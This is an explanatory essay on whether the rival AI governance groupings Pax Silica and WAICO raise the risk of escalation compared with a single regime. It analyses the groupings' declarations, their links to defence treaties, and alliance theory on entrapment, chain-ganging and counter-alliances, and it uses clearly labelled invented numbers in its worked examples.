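# Do Competing Blocs in AI Governance Raise the Risk of Escalation Compared with a Single Regime?

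## What does it mean for rival AI blocs to raise the risk of escalation?

International AI governance is the set of rules, agreements and organisations that states use to try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Two large groupings have formed since late 2025. Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains, began in December 2025 with seven signatories and had 25 by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) by the US think tank ITIF. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

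The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned that states that dislike the existing institutions set up alternatives, that adversaries such as the United States and China are especially prone to do this, and that shared goals suffer. A stronger claim is that rival blocs make conflict itself more likely than a single regime that included all the major powers would. That claim has several parts, and some could be true while others are false.

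### Blocs, regimes and what they govern

A bloc is a group of states that coordinate their AI policy and exclude a rival group or define themselves against it. A group can be a bloc without hostile intent, and its members may well deny having any. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the US State Department said at the launch of Pax Silica that the initiative was not meant to isolate any one country. Asked in November 2026 about the partners' latest declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

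*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) defines a regime, following the political scientist Stephen Krasner, as the principles, norms, rules and decision procedures, written or unwritten, around which states' expectations converge in some area. The term therefore covers more than organisations. A single regime is one set of rules and institutions that covers a given AI matter and includes all the major AI powers.

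A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same subject, with none in charge of the rest. It can contain blocs. The Carnegie Endowment expects a regime complex for AI to include some bodies with universal membership and others open only to like-minded states. Cihon and colleagues similarly treat centralisation as a spectrum: the World Trade Organization covers most but not all international trade, while environmental agreements are spread across many bodies.

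Three of the matters these arrangements govern bear directly on disputes between states: export controls, shared standards and safety commitments. Export controls are government rules that ban or license the sale of named goods, software or services abroad. For AI, the goods are mainly advanced chips and the machines that make them. Shared standards are agreed specifications and test methods. Where standards differ, a company may have to build a separate product for each market or leave one of them. Safety commitments are promises to test dangerous systems, to limit them, or to tell other governments when something goes wrong. A dispute over export controls is likely to be about the denial of goods or technology, one over standards about market access, and one over safety commitments about cheating or concealment.

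The same states can belong to rival blocs on one AI issue and share a regime on another, so any claim that the world has split into AI blocs should specify the issue. An export control aimed at a major AI power cannot belong to a single regime, because the target would have to help enforce it. The two sides could at most replace it with another rule, such as a common limit on sales to third countries. Safety rules don't face this obstacle. In November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reaffirms cooperation in enforcing the signatories' policies on sensitive technology and stresses coordinated efforts against economic coercion. In the same week, VOA reported, American and Chinese officials were preparing to discuss how to warn each other of AI safety problems and share methods of testing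 advanced systems.

### Four quantities inside one word

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), by Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, defines escalation as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. They note that escalation also happens in trade disputes and arms races, but they studied only confrontations that involved military force or might come to. They distinguish vertical escalation (new weapons or kinds of target), horizontal escalation (more territory) and political escalation (more extreme aims or fewer restraints). A slightly broader definition is more useful for AI, in which a dispute escalates when it becomes more severe, draws in more states, or moves into a new domain, such as from trade to force.

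The thresholds exist in people's minds, and the two sides may not share them. In 1995 NATO planners fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at an air-defence target in western Bosnia because the missile suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw a major escalation. Governments could easily disagree about an export rule in the same way, with one believing it is closing a loophole and the other seeing an attempt to cripple an industry. Morgan and colleagues also distrust the familiar image of an escalation ladder, because climbing a ladder takes deliberate effort, whereas states can escalate without meaning to and usually find it harder to de-escalate.

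"Raising the risk of escalation" can refer to at least four things: how often disputes start, how often they draw in other states, how severe they become, and how easily they end.

To measure how often conflicts start, researchers usually count militarised interstate disputes. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, the standard data set, records cases from 1816 to 2014 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. A ban on chip sales does not count, nor does a retaliatory ban on mineral exports, unless a state also threatens force. Rival blocs could therefore retaliate against each other for years without adding a single dispute to the data. Counting pairs of states instead of disputes can also make the spread of an existing dispute look like the start of new ones. The data set holds roughly 300 disputes for 1993 to 2001, but more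 than 500 pairs of states that took action against each other in them.

Spread has its own evidence. Peace Science Digest's *Are Alliances a Prerequisite for Multiparty War?* summarises a 2016 study by John Vasquez and Amanda Rundlett of the wars between states from 1816 to 2007. Prior alliances came before 91% of the 35 wars that involved three or more states, and before 58% of the 55 wars between two. Working back from those rounded shares, about half of the wars with a prior alliance involved a third state, against about one in nine of the wars without. That is a large difference, but it concerns wars that did break out; a war that an alliance prevented never enters the table. States that foresee a big war also have good reason to look for allies beforehand, which would produce the same pattern even if alliances spread nothing. (The Digest argues openly against NATO, and reads the result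 as a case against such organisations.)

*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) uses yearly figures on the severity of civil and interstate wars since 1946 and finds that the largest wars grew so large because the fighting intensified over time. Models that leave out this intensification cannot produce wars as large as the real ones. An arrangement that prevents no disputes might therefore still do much good by keeping them small. However, the study measures fighting, and contests over tariffs and licences may not escalate in the same way.

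Researchers have paid less attention to how conflicts end. In *Danger beyond dyads*, Corbetta and Dixon cite the political scientist Stuart Bremer's point that third parties affect how a conflict begins, develops and ends. They complain that existing records on third parties cover only military involvement. This gap matters for AI blocs because a bloc's leader could press a partner to settle or give it the means to hold out, and would probably use money, market access and chips to do either.

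Diehl (2006) observes in *Just a Phase?* that most research on international conflict examines behaviour within one phase, with little attention to how actions in that phase affect the next. This matters here because the same feature of a bloc can have opposite effects in different phases. A credible promise of joint retaliation may discourage a rival from starting a dispute, but then bring every member into the disputes that start anyway.

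### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that two rival blocs have 10 disputes a decade and that 30% of these spread to other states. A single regime has 14 disputes a decade, perhaps because common rules give members more occasions to accuse one another of breaking them, but only 15% spread. Multiplying the number of disputes by the share that spread gives 3 wider disputes a decade under rival blocs and 2.1 under a single regime.

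| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Disputes per decade | Share that spread | Wider disputes per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival blocs | 10 | 30% | 3.0 |
| Single regime | 14 | 15% | 2.1 |
| Rival blocs with stronger deterrence | 6 | 30% | 1.8 |

In the first two rows, the single regime is calmer by this measure, even though it has more disputes. The ranking reverses if the blocs deter each other well enough to cut their disputes from 10 to 6. In this example, a dispute between blocs is twice as likely to spread as one under the single regime, so the blocs are calmer only if they have fewer than 7 disputes, which is half the regime's number.

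The third row assumes that deterrence doesn't change the share of quarrels that spread, 30%, but it may. If deterrence mostly prevents minor quarrels, the six that remain are the hardest to settle. If 40% of those spread, the blocs' total returns to 2.4, which is higher than the single regime's.

The result can reverse again depending on how much more harm a wider dispute does than a contained one. If a dispute that stays between two states does one unit of harm and a wider one does ten, the first two rows give 37 units for the blocs (7 contained disputes and 3 wider ones) and about 33 for the single regime, so the regime still looks better. If a wider dispute does only three units of harm, the blocs cause 16 and the regime about 18. The totals are equal when a wider dispute does about 5.4 units, and nobody knows whether a real one over AI would do more or less than that.

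The length of disputes also affects the comparison. If disputes last two years between blocs and one year under the regime, an average of 2.0 are running at any time between blocs and 1.4 under the regime. If they instead last one year between blocs and two under the regime, perhaps because its committees move slowly, the averages are 1.0 and 2.8.

### Compared with what?

The example set "blocs" against "a single regime" as though there were one of each. There are at least five arrangements that someone might have in mind:

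- two sealed blocs, which share no members and have hardly any dealings with each other;
- overlapping blocs, where some states belong to both or the rivals also meet in common bodies;
- one regime that works, with every major power inside and rules that members mostly keep;
- one regime that fails, with the same membership on paper but deadlock, evasion or rules too weak to matter;
- no regime, with each government acting alone.

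In late 2026, the blocs seem slightly closer to overlapping than to sealed. VOA, relying on Reuters, reported that in September senior American and Chinese officials had discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. It was not yet in operation by mid-November.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, and arrive at four global outcomes: many local regimes that tolerate one another, harmonisation, full fragmentation, and a case not among the five above, in which one jurisdiction regulates early and strictly and companies adopt its rules everywhere. They expect mostly fragmentation, with some harmonisation inside blocs of aligned countries. Their model is about the costs of compliance and evasion, so it helps predict which arrangement is likely but is little help in judging which is dangerous.

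Much of the disagreement about blocs probably arises because people compare them with different alternatives. Blocs may well be safer than no regime, since they give their members somewhere to settle disputes with each other, but more dangerous than a single regime that works. A comparison is unfair to one side if it sets a realistic version of that arrangement against an ideal version of the other.

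Cihon and colleagues judge that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, which is a reason to keep the failing regime on the list. A government that tries for a single regime does not know which kind it will get, and how harmful a failure would be can matter as much as how likely it is. In the invented example, if a working regime leads to 2.1 wider disputes a decade, blocs to 3.0 and a failed regime to 4.0, the attempt lowers the expected number only when the chance of success is above about 53%. If a failed regime leads to 3.2 disputes instead, the required chance drops to about 18%.

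### The evidence available

The major powers have never spent a decade in rival AI blocs or under a single AI regime, so arguments on either side rely on earlier technology controls, about a year of experience with AI blocs, and analogy with alliances.

Alliances have by far the longest record, but they resemble AI blocs only loosely. A defence pact obliges its members to fight for one another if attacked, whereas the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the grouping of that name as a non-binding declaration of intent. Findings about alliances apply to AI blocs only to the extent that states act as if they had promised support, or expect other states to act that way. Earlier technology controls are closer in subject because they also withheld something a rival wanted. Experience with AI blocs themselves is the most direct evidence, but there is far less of it. At the invented rates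 in the first two rows, one year would bring 1.0 dispute under blocs and 1.4 under a single regime. A decade would bring about three wider disputes under blocs and about two under a single regime, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

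## What do the members of today's AI blocs promise one another?

The two Pax Silica declarations do not require members to help one another in a dispute, and official accounts of WAICO's founding agreement mention no such duty. On paper, then, these agreements are not close to defence pacts. But American officials have drafted a letter that treats membership as a choice of sides, and several Pax Silica partners have defence pacts with the United States, so a rival government would consider more than the texts.

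### The Pax Silica Declaration

Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. It covers the supply chain behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. In the Australian Department of Industry's copy of the text, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), the signatories mostly "affirm", "recognize", "believe" and "encourage", verbs diplomats use to avoid creating an obligation.

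The declaration comes closest to a promise late in the text, where the signatories "intend" to strengthen their economic and national security cooperation, including by "complementary actions as appropriate" against non-market policies. A government that did nothing could say that no action was appropriate. The signatories also agree that it is important to cooperate in enforcing "our respective policies" on sensitive technology. Because the policies are "respective", each government keeps its own export rules, and Singapore does not take on an American ban by signing. The declaration has no clause on armed attack, economic coercion or withdrawal. Since it isn't a treaty, a member can presumably withdraw just by announcing it.

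Governments that joined Pax Silica have stressed how little it binds them. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), called the declaration non-binding two days after the signing. The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June 2026 (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Before signing, it told member states that the declaration was "not legally binding" and that joining would not affect EU export controls or the screening of foreign investment, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. Although the partnership is meant to secure supply, the Commission also planned to ask Washington, the leading partner, to confirm that the EU would get advanced chips without any export restrictions.

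The published text names no adversary. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* contains a sharper version, which has "coercive dependencies" where the Australian text has "excessive dependencies" and refers to protecting technology from "countries or entities of concern". NE Global doesn't say where this version came from. If it was an earlier draft, someone removed the phrases that pointed most obviously at China.

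American officials have been less careful in interviews. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state leading the initiative, told Politico that partners could "basically block" China's Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of overseas infrastructure investment, by denying China the chance to buy ports and highways. Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve Pax Silica Through AI* quotes the remark. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, sees an attempt to build an economic order rather than merely to deny things to China, and notes that views on China differ within the Trump administration. Helberg's remark may matter as much as the text for the risk of escalation, because Beijing will react to what it thinks the grouping is for.

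Pax Silica's membership has grown quickly, and published counts differ slightly. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported ten new signatories at a summit in late June. A newsletter, AI Central's *Tug-of-War*, counted 24 members after that summit, including the EU, whereas Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counted 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. ITIF counted 25 in August, and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, counted 26 in November. The counts probably differ partly because sources treat the EU and Taiwan differently. The Atlantic Council had earlier described Taiwan as a partner that had not signed. Countries joining later may also explain some of the difference, since a note by the Lithuanian Government Chancellery, *Pažyma dėl bendradarbiavimo su Jungtinėmis Amerikos Valstijomis* (2026), records a 28 August proposal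 that Lithuania join.

A larger group has made even weaker promises. At the June summit, 35 countries and regions signed a joint AI Opportunity Statement, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026). The signatories favour pro-growth policy over strict regulation of AI. They also agreed to explore exporting packages of AI technology together, as Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reported. Signing the statement does not make a country a member of Pax Silica, so reports of "35 members" are mistaken.

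### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten of the partners signed a second text: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Much of it, as Tulsa Today reproduces it, defines what they want to protect. "Sensitive technologies" are the goods, software, materials and knowledge behind AI supply chains that would give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage, if they acquired them. "Critical infrastructure" covers ports, transport, communications and energy networks as well as digital platforms. (The text uses "super intelligence" throughout, with a footnote to the effect that some participants mean artificial intelligence by it.)

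These definitions are broad enough that they could cover a Chinese company's bid for a container terminal, the theft of a chip design, or a cyberattack on a data centre's power supply. So the ten governments have agreed that many different disputes concern all of them. Have they also agreed to act when one arises?

The clause on coordinated efforts against economic coercion creates no duty to act, because the signatories don't define coercion, set up a way of deciding whether it has happened, or specify what members must do in response. The clause on enforcement repeats the December wording, including "respective policies". When the US Commerce Department moved that same month to restrict remote access to advanced chips, the declaration didn't require the other nine signatories to copy the rule.

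The closing lines come closer to the language of an alliance. The signatories call the protection of technology and infrastructure "a shared endeavor" and affirm that each participant's security "is strengthened by the vigilance of all". These lines also name no event that would trigger a response and require no action from any signatory. The signatories make only one concrete commitment, which is to set up working groups. Of the five proposed, one would cover security and resilience and another "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs". If those groups later agree on common lists or a procedure for responding to coercion, the commitment could become firmer without a new declaration.

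If China stopped selling Japan gallium, a metal used in some chips, to punish it for a political statement, Japan could cite the San Francisco text and ask the other signatories for help, but each could refuse without breaking its word. Japan would have a slightly stronger claim on Australia, because the two governments have separately committed to consult each other on economic security emergencies linked to coercion, according to Digital Watch's *Australia and Japan expand cooperation on AI, supply chains and resilience*. That is only a promise to talk, but it specifies when the commitment applies and what the governments will then do, which the ten-country declaration does not.

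Beijing criticized the declaration but, as far as is publicly known, made no specific threats. The foreign ministry first objected to closed, exclusive groupings. On 25 November, a commentary in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, accused the ten signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain" and predicted that excluding China would raise their costs and lose their companies markets, but it proposed no countermeasure. A newspaper commentary is weak evidence of what a government will do, though, and China could easily retaliate against one signatory without mentioning the declaration.

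### WAICO's founding agreement

WAICO has a more formal basis than Pax Silica because its founding agreement creates an organisation with a headquarters. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation on AI and its global governance. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software.

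An agreement that founds an intergovernmental organisation normally binds the states that ratify it, so WAICO's members are probably under stronger legal obligations than Pax Silica's. Those obligations probably require little, since founding agreements usually deal with dues, voting and legal status. Neither the Chinese ministry nor RCC mentions any duty to help a member that another state coerces or attacks, and such a duty would be unusual in a body for technical standards.

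They don't describe how a member can leave, either. If the agreement has no withdrawal clause, general treaty law applies. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may then withdraw if all the parties consent. Otherwise it may withdraw only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

The 29 founders, which signed on 16 July 2026, included Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), which brings the total to at least 34. The Standard's count of 37 in November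 is consistent with that.

Whether WAICO is a bloc is debatable. Its stated purpose is to benefit all humanity. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told its launch conference that every nation needs a seat at the table. At the same event, President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as China's answer to the call of the Global South. The term "bloc" fits mainly because almost every member of Pax Silica has stayed out and Washington treats WAICO as a rival.

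### Set beside NATO's Article 5

The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 is the best-known defence pact. In Article 5 its members agree that an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America "shall be considered an attack against them all". Each then "will assist" the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force".

| | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration | WAICO agreement | North Atlantic Treaty |
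|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 7 at first; about 25 by late 2026 | 10 | 29 founders; 37 by November 2026 | 12 at first; 32 now |
| Subject | AI supply chains | Sensitive technology and infrastructure | AI cooperation, standards and governance | Collective defence |
| Legally binding | No | No sign of it | Probably, once ratified | Yes |
| If a member suffers economic coercion | No clause | Coordination is "important" | No duty in official accounts | Consultation, if a member thinks its security is threatened |
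| If a member suffers armed attack | No clause | No clause | No duty in official accounts | Each member must assist, by means it chooses |
| Leaving | No clause; no legal barrier | No clause; no legal barrier | Not described in official accounts | One year's notice |

Article 5 commits NATO members to help an ally under attack, but it leaves them more discretion than people often assume. Each member takes such action "as it deems necessary", so one that sent medical supplies and no troops could argue that it had complied. That wording is nearly as loose as "as appropriate" in the AI texts, but it only lets members choose how to help. Signatories to the San Francisco text may also choose whether to help.

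Features such as a joint command and troops stationed on one another's territory also make NATO's promise believable. Pax Silica has working groups and what the Atlantic Council describes as "concierge" services for members that want to buy American AI products. Its main hold over members is the prospect of chips and investment. A member might follow Washington into a trade dispute to keep that prospect, but a government that expects to lose more from Chinese retaliation than it gains from American goodwill has no legal obligation to go along.

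### The August letter and the states in between

In August 2026 American officials were preparing to ask more of the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to them, summarised in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). In it, officials described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as "a commitment" that countries could not combine with membership of China's framework, although the draft did not name China. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," they wrote. A US official told Reuters that it was hard to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while signing up to a Chinese initiative with a competing vision (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*).

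The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether the wording would change first. The State Department declined to comment on leaked documents. It is unconfirmed whether the letter was sent. If it was, it had not worked by November, when The Standard still described Kazakhstan as straddling the two groupings.

AI Central argues that joining both Pax Silica and WAICO involves no formal contradiction, since Pax Silica deals with physical inputs such as minerals and chips while WAICO deals with governance standards and training. The texts contain no exclusivity clause, so this is formally correct. In practice, the division is less clear. WAICO intends to harmonise technical standards, and signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement have agreed to explore exporting whole AI packages together. A country that built its public services on an American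 package might find it hard to follow a WAICO standard that the package did not meet. The draft letter treated this compatibility problem, which engineers and buyers could often solve, as a question of loyalty.

Kazakhstan is the only state known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. It signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June, and the State Department celebrated it as the first member from Central Asia. About three weeks later, it signed WAICO's agreement. Kazakhstan has large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need, so both sides have reason to court it. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, attended WAICO's launch and said it could become a leading international institution for AI.

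Singapore and Australia maintain ties with Beijing, but not through any shared organisation. The Standard reported that their prime ministers met Chinese leaders within days of signing in San Francisco. Australia agreed to a bilateral dialogue on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's Lawrence Wong spoke of practical cooperation on AI in healthcare and manufacturing. Washington had little basis to object to the Australian dialogue in principle, because it was discussing an incident channel with China too.

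Whether the blocs are overlapping or sealed depends partly on these in-between states. Kazakhstan might refuse to join a collective measure, or tell each side what the other would tolerate. The two sides could also quarrel over Kazakhstan, especially if one of them tried to reserve its minerals. An effective ban on dual membership would remove both the chance that Kazakhstan plays such a role and the risk that it becomes the object of a quarrel. But the ban would also require some means of punishing a state that refused to choose, which could itself cause a dispute. With only one dual member, the immediate effect of a ban would be small. Cutting off the bilateral ties that Australia and Singapore maintain would change far more, but the reported passages of the letter contain no such demand.

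### Partners that are also military allies

Several states in Pax Silica have separate defence arrangements with the United States. The table covers all ten San Francisco signatories apart from the United States, and some later members, including the Philippines. The Philippines' entry could alter the region's security arrangements, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*.

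| Pax Silica member | Defence commitment involving the United States |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Germany, Netherlands, Sweden | North Atlantic Treaty |
| Japan | Bilateral treaty, 1960 |
| South Korea | Bilateral treaty, 1953 |
| Philippines | Bilateral treaty, 1951 |
| Australia | ANZUS Treaty, 1951 |
| Qatar | No treaty; presidential order of October 2025 |
| India, Israel, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | No mutual defence treaty |
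| Kazakhstan | None; allied with Russia |

Four of the nine partners that signed in San Francisco therefore have a treaty of this kind. The Pacific treaties are a little looser than Article 5, in that each party declares that it would act to meet the common danger according to its own constitutional processes. In October 2025 President Trump also ordered that the United States would treat an armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to its own peace and security. A later president can revoke the order, but while it stands, it and the San Francisco Declaration both cover Qatar's critical infrastructure.

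A dispute could spread from economic agreements to military ones, or the reverse. Ordinary trade coercion would not trigger a defence treaty, because these treaties apply to armed attack. Sabotage is harder to classify. In 2019 the United States and Japan affirmed that a cyberattack could in some circumstances count as an armed attack under their treaty. If hackers disabled a Japanese port that handled chipmaking equipment, all ten signatories could see the attack as a threat to infrastructure they had agreed to protect, and Japan and the United States would also have to decide whether their defence treaty applied.

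The opposite route seems more likely to widen a dispute. If Chinese and Philippine ships clashed in the South China Sea, the 1951 treaty might bring in the United States, which might then ask its Pax Silica partners to stop supplying certain goods to China. Singapore and India have no duty to defend the Philippines and would probably stay out of the fighting, but they could come under pressure to join the economic side of the conflict, and China might retaliate against them.

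It is unclear how much of that pressure would come from the bloc itself. According to the Atlantic Council, the United States coordinated its October 2022 controls on chips and chipmaking equipment with Japan and the Netherlands, more than three years before the Dutch joined Pax Silica. Washington can ask close allies for such help with or without a declaration. The bloc probably matters more for partners such as India and the Emirates, which have no defence treaty giving the United States a claim to their support.

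Some of WAICO's founders also belong to defence pacts, but China is not a party to these and owes no defence under them. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia and Tajikistan are all members of the Collective Security Treaty Organization, which is led by Moscow. Brazil, another founder, is a party with the United States to the Rio Treaty of 1947, under which an armed attack on one state in the Americas counts as an attack on all of them.

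Some older conflicts line up with the new blocs. India and Pakistan exchanged strikes in May 2025, and Israel and Iran fought a twelve-day war the following month. India and Israel are now in Pax Silica, and Pakistan and Iran have signed WAICO's agreement. AI policy caused neither conflict, and no clause would draw the other members into a new conflict. But if fighting resumed, each side would have partners that control goods its opponent wants, and asking them to withhold chips or minerals would be an obvious first request for support.

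## How can an alliance commitment spread a dispute or contain it?

A promise of support affects the government that gives it, the one that receives it, and their rival. A dispute spreads if the giver feels obliged to join a quarrel it would otherwise have avoided, if the receiver takes more risks because it expects help, or if the rival gathers allies of its own. The dispute stays small if the promise deters the rival or if the giver persuades its partner to settle.

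Nearly all the theory is about defence pacts and war, so to apply it to AI we have to ask what an agreement would need to contain for the same mechanism to work. The invented examples below all involve the same three parties: a leader that designs the most advanced AI chips, a smaller partner that hosts data centres, and a rival that refines most of the world's gallium.

### Entrapment and abandonment

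Glenn Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, describes two fears that allies have. One is entrapment, in which an ally pulls them into a conflict over interests they share only partly or not at all. The other is abandonment, in which the ally breaks its promise when they need it. Reducing one fear tends to increase the other. A government that backs its ally in every quarrel gives the ally little reason to leave, but the ally can more easily drag it into a fight.

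Whether a commitment spreads or contains a dispute depends on how much each ally needs the other. Snyder notes that the stronger ally usually depends less on its partner's direct help, but may still badly want to keep the partner out of the rival's hands. Suppose the partner seizes smuggled chips bound for the rival, which responds by cutting off the partner's gallium. The stronger ally doesn't care about the chips, but it joins the dispute by imposing sanctions on the rival because it fears that the partner will otherwise make peace by moving its data centres to the rival's technology.

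Onea (2024), in *How to entrap your protector*, describes "classic" entrapment, in which a partner deliberately draws the alliance leader into a conflict by putting itself in danger of defeat and influencing opinion inside the leader's country. His case is the Ottoman Empire, which drew Britain into the Crimean War. He expects the strategy to succeed when the partner's allegiance gives the leader an advantage over other great powers, and when the arrangement is informal, with no clear limit to the commitment. An AI bloc could easily meet both conditions, since leaders compete for members and prefer non-binding texts.

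Onea also describes the reverse, in which the leader draws the partner into a dispute. The partner goes along because it wants rewards or fears punishment, as when Warsaw Pact members joined the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. In an AI alliance, the clause most likely to have this effect is one that makes members automatically adopt each other's export controls. If the leader bans sales to the rival over a spying case, the partner's companies must stop selling too, and the rival has a reason to retaliate against both. Without the clause, the partner could decline, and the rival would have some reason to spare it.

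Many scholars doubt that entrapment happens often, and some say they can find hardly any clear cases. Part of the difficulty is definition, because a government that goes to war for an ally nearly always has some interest of its own at stake by then. Onea's test is whether the leader would have fought without the partner's efforts to bring it in. This question is sensible but hard to answer from archives, and he applies the test in depth to only one crisis.

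### Allies too important to lose

A state may follow its ally into war without being tricked, because it could not survive the ally's defeat. Christensen and Jack Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, call this chain-ganging. The opposite error is buck-passing, in which each state leaves the others to stop an aggressor. Christensen and Snyder follow the theorist Kenneth Waltz in arguing that both errors occur when there are several great powers. When there are only two superpowers, neither depends on small allies for survival, and no other state is strong enough to stop an aggressor for them.

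Christensen and Snyder add a second condition to explain which error occurs. If governments believe attackers have the advantage, they expect an ally to collapse quickly, so they rush to its aid. If they believe defenders have the advantage, they expect the ally to hold out, so they wait. Christensen and Snyder argue that the first belief led to chain-ganging before 1914 and the second to buck-passing before 1939, and that both times leaders believed nearly the opposite of what was true about military technology.

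It's not obvious whether AI has two major powers or several. The United States and China have far larger AI industries than most of their partners, which should make chain-ganging less likely. But one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, so Washington could hardly treat a threat to the Netherlands as minor. In *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, Richey (2020) regards the region as having several major powers and expects rivalry between Washington and Beijing to leave American allies less room to hedge.

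In AI, the nearest equivalent of believing that attack has the advantage is probably believing that a lead of a few months will settle the competition. Members that believe this feel they must act before seeing how an ally copes with an embargo. An agreement would encourage chain-ganging if it pooled chip production so tightly that no member could run its factories without the others. A clause that gives the group a duty to respond, but assigns no member a share of the work, encourages buck-passing. Suppose the rival cuts off one partner's gallium and five other members each hold a year's stockpile. Each may wait for another to retaliate first. The dispute stays small, but the rival learns that it can pressure members one at a time.

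### Emboldenment

A partner that expects rescue may take risks it would otherwise avoid, which economists call moral hazard. Onea distinguishes this from classic entrapment, in which the partner knows that the leader is reluctant to help and sets out to change the leader's mind. An emboldened partner assumes, perhaps wrongly, that help will come. Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021), in *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, list reckless partners among the main worries of critics of American alliances. These critics also fear that Washington adopts its partners' interests as its own and fights to protect its reputation for keeping promises.

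A compensation fund in an AI agreement could embolden a member to provoke a rival state if it repays losses regardless of who started the dispute. Suppose a member would gain $4 billion by seizing a data centre that belongs to a company from the rival state, but would lose $10 billion when the rival retaliated. Without compensation, it would leave the data centre alone. If the fund repays 70% of any member's losses from coercion, the member loses only $3 billion and makes a net gain of $1 billion, while the other members pay $7 billion for a dispute they didn't choose.

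In *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2014) accept that allies behave more aggressively when others bear some of their losses, but show that this can also deter rivals. In the example, a rival that knows the fund exists has less reason to threaten a gallium ban, because a partner that recovers most of its losses is unlikely to give in. The fund might therefore cause one dispute and prevent another, and its overall effect depends on which side is more inclined to start a dispute.

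### Counter-alliances and lost ties

Allies may also frighten a state that had no plan to attack them. Jervis (1978) observes in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* that measures which make one state safer tend to make others less safe. Suppose the leader and its partners build a shared two-year stockpile of gallium to protect themselves against a cut-off. The stockpile would also let them impose sanctions on the rival without fear of retaliation. The rival can't be sure which purpose they have in mind, so it signs its own pact with other mineral producers.

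Glenn Snyder's version of this spiral assumes that no state is aggressive but none can know that about the others, that the states are roughly equal in strength, and that there is no time to form an alliance once war begins. The last assumption fits AI quite well, because chip factories take years to build and governments have to secure suppliers before a crisis. People disagree about the first assumption. Snyder concedes that an alliance against a clearly expansionist state is not self-defeating, so anyone who thinks the rival is bent on expansion will find the argument unpersuasive.

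A counter-alliance could cancel the benefit of the original alliance. In *Unpacking Alliances*, Benson reports John Vasquez's argument that a single alliance may ease tensions but often prompts adversaries to form another, which adds uncertainty and increases the total military power on both sides.

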